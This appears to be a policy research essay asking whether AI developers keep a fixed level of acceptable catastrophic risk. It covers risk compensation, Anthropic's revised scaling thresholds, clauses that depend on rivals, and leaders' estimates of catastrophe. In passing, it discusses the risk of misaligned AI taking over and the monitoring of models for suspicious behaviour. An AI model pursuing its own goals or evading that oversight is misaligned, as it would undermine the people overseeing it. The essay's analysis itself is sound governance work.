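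He also gives an example of two countries that could race to superintelligence. For each country, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence while its rival waits, 60 percent if its rival builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush therefore has a reason to rush too, but if it expects its rival to wait, rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk. Both racing and waiting can be stable, and a country can cause a race by assuming that its rival will rush.

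Different safety techniques would change this example in opposite directions. The last two rows of the table extend Carlsmith's numbers.

| | Risk if one country rushes and the other waits | Risk if neither rushes | Risk added by rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's example | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| A technique that halves the risk either way | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| A technique that works only for those who take their time | 50% | 5% | 45 points |

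The first technique weakens the case for restraint by making rushing less frightening, as the theory of risk compensation predicts, while the second strengthens it. A tool that a company can add to any model in a day is more like the first, and research that needs months of careful testing on each new model is more like the second.

Carlsmith's preferred form of restraint would still let developers use safety progress to build more capable systems. He wants safety standards at every stage of development, with a realistic way for developers to meet them and move on. He thinks governments and companies are less likely to adopt restrictions that offer no way forward. A better safety technique would therefore help developers meet the standards and reach the next stage sooner.

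This view and the fixed-target argument differ on how long restraint would last without the technique. If developers would have waited indefinitely, the technique causes them to go ahead, and the extra risk counts against it. Carlsmith doubts that the world could keep up a ban for several decades, because too many actors could build dangerous AI and political leaders change. If restraint is going to fail on a certain date anyway, safety progress made before then lowers the risk on that date without causing an offsetting increase in risk.

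For a single company, that date may be close. A company that is ahead can slow down until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". The leading US companies are only a few months apart, so one that refuses to fall behind can hold back for only a few months, and a safety technique can save it no more time than that. Companies that kept an agreement to slow down together could hold back for longer, so later safety techniques would have more delay to remove.

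### Where an offset could appear now

Safety concerns seem to be holding back public release most clearly at Anthropic, which has models it could sell but is waiting for better classifiers. Better safeguards could also have let OpenAI release Astra more widely at an earlier date, if cybersecurity concerns were the only cause of the delay.

Faster training and internal use could offset the benefits of safety research at both companies, but the delays known so far lasted only weeks. Better containment of AI agents, closer monitoring and stronger protection for model weights are most likely to shorten these delays. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, even removing Anthropic's training delay would hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

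There is less evidence that the other large developers are holding back. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call on behalf of SpaceXAI, but an endorsement doesn't show that his company is building more slowly than it could. If a developer is already at its performance boundary, or would ignore the danger anyway, outside safety research that it adopts should lower risk without speeding up its development.

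Anthropic has delayed a training run until January at the earliest. If the company postpones it again because its security isn't ready, outsiders will have good evidence that safety concerns are holding the run back and that better security could let it start sooner. If the run starts in January, they will struggle to tell whether Anthropic met its security standard or went ahead because the date had arrived.

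## Whether developers keep to a stable level of acceptable risk

If a developer has a fixed risk target, its limit should stay the same from year to year, apply equally to different kinds of catastrophe, and not change when a rival lowers its safety standards or profits rise. The leading developers' safety frameworks don't give a number that would let outsiders check this directly. But the companies have published their rules, revised them many times and sometimes acted on them, so outsiders have at least a partial record to examine.

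### Capability thresholds instead of probabilities

In aviation, civil nuclear power and food safety, regulators agree internationally on how much risk is acceptable. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wanted governments to do the same for AI at a summit in February 2025. Its *AI risk thresholds* recommended starting with rough stand-ins, such as a model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it, and replacing them with numbers where possible.

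AI companies still use capability thresholds as stand-ins for a level of acceptable risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels".

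| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger safeguards | Capability thresholds | High or Critical capability | Critical capability levels |
| What happens if safeguards fall short | Anthropic reports the risk and explains its decision. It promises to delay only in certain situations. | No release at High. At Critical, development also needs safeguards. | No general release until a company body accepts the safety case |
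| Effect of rivals' conduct | Several safeguards are recommendations to the whole industry | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them |

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its safety framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, because Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

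A capability threshold determines when a company needs stronger safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place. Anthropic's standard for the weapons threshold is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. People who agree on every fact about a model could still disagree about whether an increase in that likelihood is significant.

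Anthropic also states some of its risk estimates in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely" and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Reading these phrases as 1 percent and 70 percent puts the remaining risk at no more than 0.3 percent, while reading them as 5 percent and 55 percent puts it at up to 2.25 percent, more than seven times as high. Anthropic's estimate could therefore shift substantially within that range while the wording stayed the same.

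### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, so it has the longest public record of revisions. Its rules on AI that speeds up AI research changed the most.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. An older threshold, for models that can copy themselves and adapt without help, becomes a checkpoint that only prompts more testing and preparation. |
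| March 2025 | The new threshold splits in two: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the entry-level threshold and keeps a version of the higher one. |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it means the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. |
| July 2026 | Anthropic rules out the case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. |

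Anthropic made the February change when it was finding it hard to show that its models were below the old threshold. Two weeks earlier, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the entry-level threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

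This looks like a limit that moves when a model gets close to it, but a developer with a fixed risk target would also move a capability threshold if it learned that the capability was less dangerous than it had thought. Anthropic gave that reason in October 2024, when it concluded that the early signs of self-copying it had chosen as a trigger didn't call for stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month a model first required its stricter security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people the standard had to stop. It gave a similar reason, saying that the few employees who could steal a model barely affected the risk.

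Some revisions added protection. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels, and better information about danger can't explain it. Under the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks below acceptable levels. The new policy explains that the old one aimed at acceptable absolute levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and that a company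 that paused alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they disliked this change at first but came round to it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have hurt the company more. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

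If a pause was always unlikely, the company's actual risk limit may have changed less in February than its written one. In that case, the earlier text was also never good evidence of a fixed target.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a doubling of the rate of progress, whether observed or expected. Suppose that in a normal year the company triples the computing power it uses and its methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, it would make two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling the researchers' output would not necessarily achieve this.

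The July revision made the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic declared it met four months later. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces how the company's account changed in its filings for going public. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it declared the threshold met on the basis of expectations.

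Anthropic had not observed the doubling in its current models, so it could have waited if it only wanted to avoid its own thresholds. It had also written a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. But outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic has kept some of them private.

Anthropic doesn't have to stop when it meets the threshold, but it plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep detailed records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, test its models' alignment systematically, and strengthen its internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards. It also recommends that any developer at this point be able to resist theft by top-tier states, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

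In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy page, updated on December 2, still listed the July version as current. By then, it had announced the training delay and the 14-day wait before using new models for research. Its plans for the threshold include neither measure, so Anthropic went beyond them in practice. The timing suggests that it adopted the measures partly because of its view of faster research, but doesn't show that it did so because the threshold had been met.

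### Different limits for different dangers

Anthropic makes its firmest promise about the best-understood danger, ordinary chemical and biological weapons, where it commits to keep or improve its current protections whatever its rivals do. For AI that automates research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level". A fixed target across all dangers would set the same limit on the chance of catastrophe in both cases, but Anthropic makes the weaker promise about the danger that could be larger.

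Anthropic's written rules are also a poor guide to what it does about hacking. According to Williams and Freund, the February 2026 policy dropped its references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Yet the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, so it had a limit for this risk that wasn't in its framework.

OpenAI does have formal levels for hacking, but it slowed down before it was sure that Astra had reached the higher one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). At that point the two companies had written different rules but behaved similarly.

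### When the limit depends on rivals

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. For future dangers, it now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

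The argument for such clauses is that a company adds little danger by matching a rival's weaker safeguards if the rival's model is already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains why this holds only under certain conditions. The company first has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and both are hard to judge from outside.

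Even when the company judges correctly, the risk can rise. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 99 percent of attackers and its rival's stop 50 percent. An attacker who tries both models succeeds about half the time. If the first company also lowers its safeguards to 50 percent, that success rate stays about the same if exactly the same attackers get through both, but rises to 75 percent if the two systems fail independently.

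Accidents are a clearer problem, because their number depends on how many people use each model. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and the first has one serious accident per million users while the second has four. Together they have 500 accidents. If the first company relaxes its precautions until its accident rate matches the second's, the total rises to 800.

GovAI also describes two ways in which these clauses could weaken standards. If one company abandons its safeguards, the clauses could immediately allow all the others to do the same. Standards could also slip gradually, with each company making a change that seems too small to matter. If each company that moves accepts 5 percent more risk than the last one to move, the accepted risk doubles after 15 moves.

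To prevent this, OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm that the danger has changed, admit publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase overall risk. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve a risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. These conditions make a sudden collapse in standards less likely, but they do less to prevent gradual loosening, because each small step could meet them.

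A rival's conduct can also raise the standard. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost. If it is close to building a model that crosses its research threshold and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if it loses its lead. Because rivals can raise or lower the standard, a company with such a policy could accept a very different level of risk in two years without changing its rules.

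There is less evidence about profits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's October filing as saying that it would not slow down alone and that it would lose to rivals unless AI came to improve itself. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run, so the filing was a poor guide to its next decision. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Neither case shows whether higher stakes changed the risk either company accepts.

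### What leaders' estimates of catastrophe leave open

Some leaders of AI developers have estimated the danger from AI as a whole. In October 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025, he put the chance that things go very badly at 25 percent, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same month. Elon Musk spoke in February 2025 of a 20 percent chance of annihilation, shortly after his company xAI released Grok 3.

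It is tempting to conclude that these men accept a risk of 20 or 25 percent. The estimates even look stable, as a fixed target would predict. But they cover every developer, and a leader may believe that stopping his own company would not lower them. What a developer accepts is the difference its own choice makes:

Risk accepted = risk if it continues − risk if it stops

Suppose two leaders both publicly estimate the total risk at 25 percent. One thinks it would rise to 28 percent without his company, because less careful rivals would take its place. By his own estimate, he is reducing the risk by three percentage points. The other thinks it would fall to 15 percent without his company, so he is accepting ten percentage points of extra risk.

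In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that its existence could lower the overall risk. He argues that "with the right choices, we can make [the risks] very small", and rejects the picture of AI as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Even if this belief is sincere, it may be a weak limit, because a developer that thinks its rivals are worse can justify almost any risk as long as it stays a little more careful than they are. The promise to stop would set an absolute limit, but Amodei doesn't give a probability at which it would apply.

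Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts that the risks can become very small without arguing for it. He thinks Amodei has to make this claim because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn with confidence how to align superintelligence. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects that making the risks very small would require an international agreement.

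Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic, made a related criticism of an earlier essay by Amodei. He put the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40 percent. He thought it would still be perhaps 20 percent if Anthropic had a three-month lead and spent that time on safety, and he objected to any suggestion that the company had solved the problem. One reader of his criticism didn't think the essay suggested this, and noted that Amodei's call for legislation implies that he sees substantial danger even if the leading company acts responsibly.

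Greenblatt's 20 percent is more relevant to the fixed-target argument than the leaders' totals, because it is conditional on how a careful leading company behaves. But even if he is right, it doesn't follow that Anthropic accepts 20 percent. The company may have a low target and an estimate of the risk that is far too optimistic.

### A higher standard for stronger models

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its next models had to meet "a higher standard of alignment and security", and delayed training to work towards it. The company may now accept less risk than before, or the models may have become more dangerous, so that it needs better safeguards just to keep risk at the same level.

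Suppose a model would cause 100 units of expected harm without safeguards, and the safeguards prevent 90 percent of it, leaving 10 units. If the next model would cause 400 units without safeguards, its safeguards have to prevent 97.5 percent to leave the same 10. A developer that raises its standard from 90 to 97.5 percent is therefore keeping its risk target fixed. Only a standard above 97.5 percent would show that the developer had lowered the risk it accepts. A standard of 95 percent would sound much stricter than the old one but would leave 20 units, twice the expected harm.

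Anthropic's explanations suggest an aim of keeping up with danger at least as much as one of getting ahead of it. Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to ensure that safety measures keep up with development. In his September essay, Amodei likewise wanted slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

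But there is some evidence that developers have tightened their standards. Amodei wrote in the same essay that the risks called for more prudence than Anthropic had shown before, and that investing in prevention was no longer enough. The company then gave up more time and staff than its written policy required. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. These measures show that the companies take the danger more seriously, but to show that they accept less of it, someone would have to measure the remaining risk and compare it with the level a year earlier.

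### Four alternatives to a fixed target

The record so far does not fit a strictly fixed target well, so something else may set a developer's limit. The developer in the first worked example accepts a 2 percent risk at step 10. A technique that halves the danger of every step would reduce that risk to 1 percent if nothing else changed.

Under a limit set **relative to rivals**, the developer accepts whatever risk its rivals run. If they also run 2 percent and don't get the technique, the developer can go back to 2 percent without exceeding their risk. If they get it and keep the gain, their risk falls to 1 percent and so does the developer's limit. The clauses on rivals and Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment fit this rule.

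A developer driven by **process** releases a model once it has finished a set list of tests, reports and reviews. A safety technique that isn't on the list makes the model safer without changing the release date, while one that speeds up a step brings the release forward, whatever its effect on risk. Parts of Anthropic's system work like this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, due in January 2027, of building an internal method that finds ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. The company met this goal in October and took it off its list.

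A developer **driven by public pressure** slows down after visible failures and speeds up when they become rare. This can be worse than a fixed target, because visible failures may not track the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a technique halves visible failures but cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 2 to 1.5 percent. If the developer then doubles its pace, and both double as a result, visible failures return to their old level but the risk of catastrophe rises to 3 percent. OpenAI's August pause partly fits this pattern, since it followed the attack on Hugging Face. But the company also cited early evidence about Astra, which hadn't harmed anyone.

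**Tightening with capability.** The developer accepts less risk from stronger models, perhaps because a failure would be harder to reverse or because the developer has more to lose. If its limit falls by 0.1 percentage points for every step beyond step 10, the developer stops at step 15, where both the risk and the limit are 1.5 percent. Amodei's call for more prudence fits this rule, but the evidence so far can't show whether developers are lowering their limits or keeping them fixed while models become more dangerous.

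| What sets the limit | Risk after the technique | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 2% | 100% |
| Rivals' risk, if they lack the technique | 2% | 100% |
| Rivals' risk, if they have it and keep the gain | 1% | 0% |
| Process, if no step becomes quicker | 1% | 0% |
| Public pressure, in the example above | 3% | 300% |
| Limit that tightens with capability | 1.5% | 50% |

In the public-pressure row, the safety gain is only half a point, because the technique does less about catastrophes than about visible failures.

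Developers probably follow a mixture of these rules, and OpenAI's latest proposal combines several. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would apply to all developers because, OpenAI argues, a company that holds back alone can fall behind. They would also rise as confidence in safety improves, so the rules would include something close to risk compensation.

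The closest thing to a fixed target is Anthropic's limit on help with ordinary biological weapons. The company has kept its protections there through every revision since May 2025, and promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. The most direct evidence of offset also comes from this area, in the release of Fable 5. For AI that speeds up AI research, the threshold has changed several times and the company's promises depend on its rivals, so it is much harder to predict what the company would do with a safety gain.
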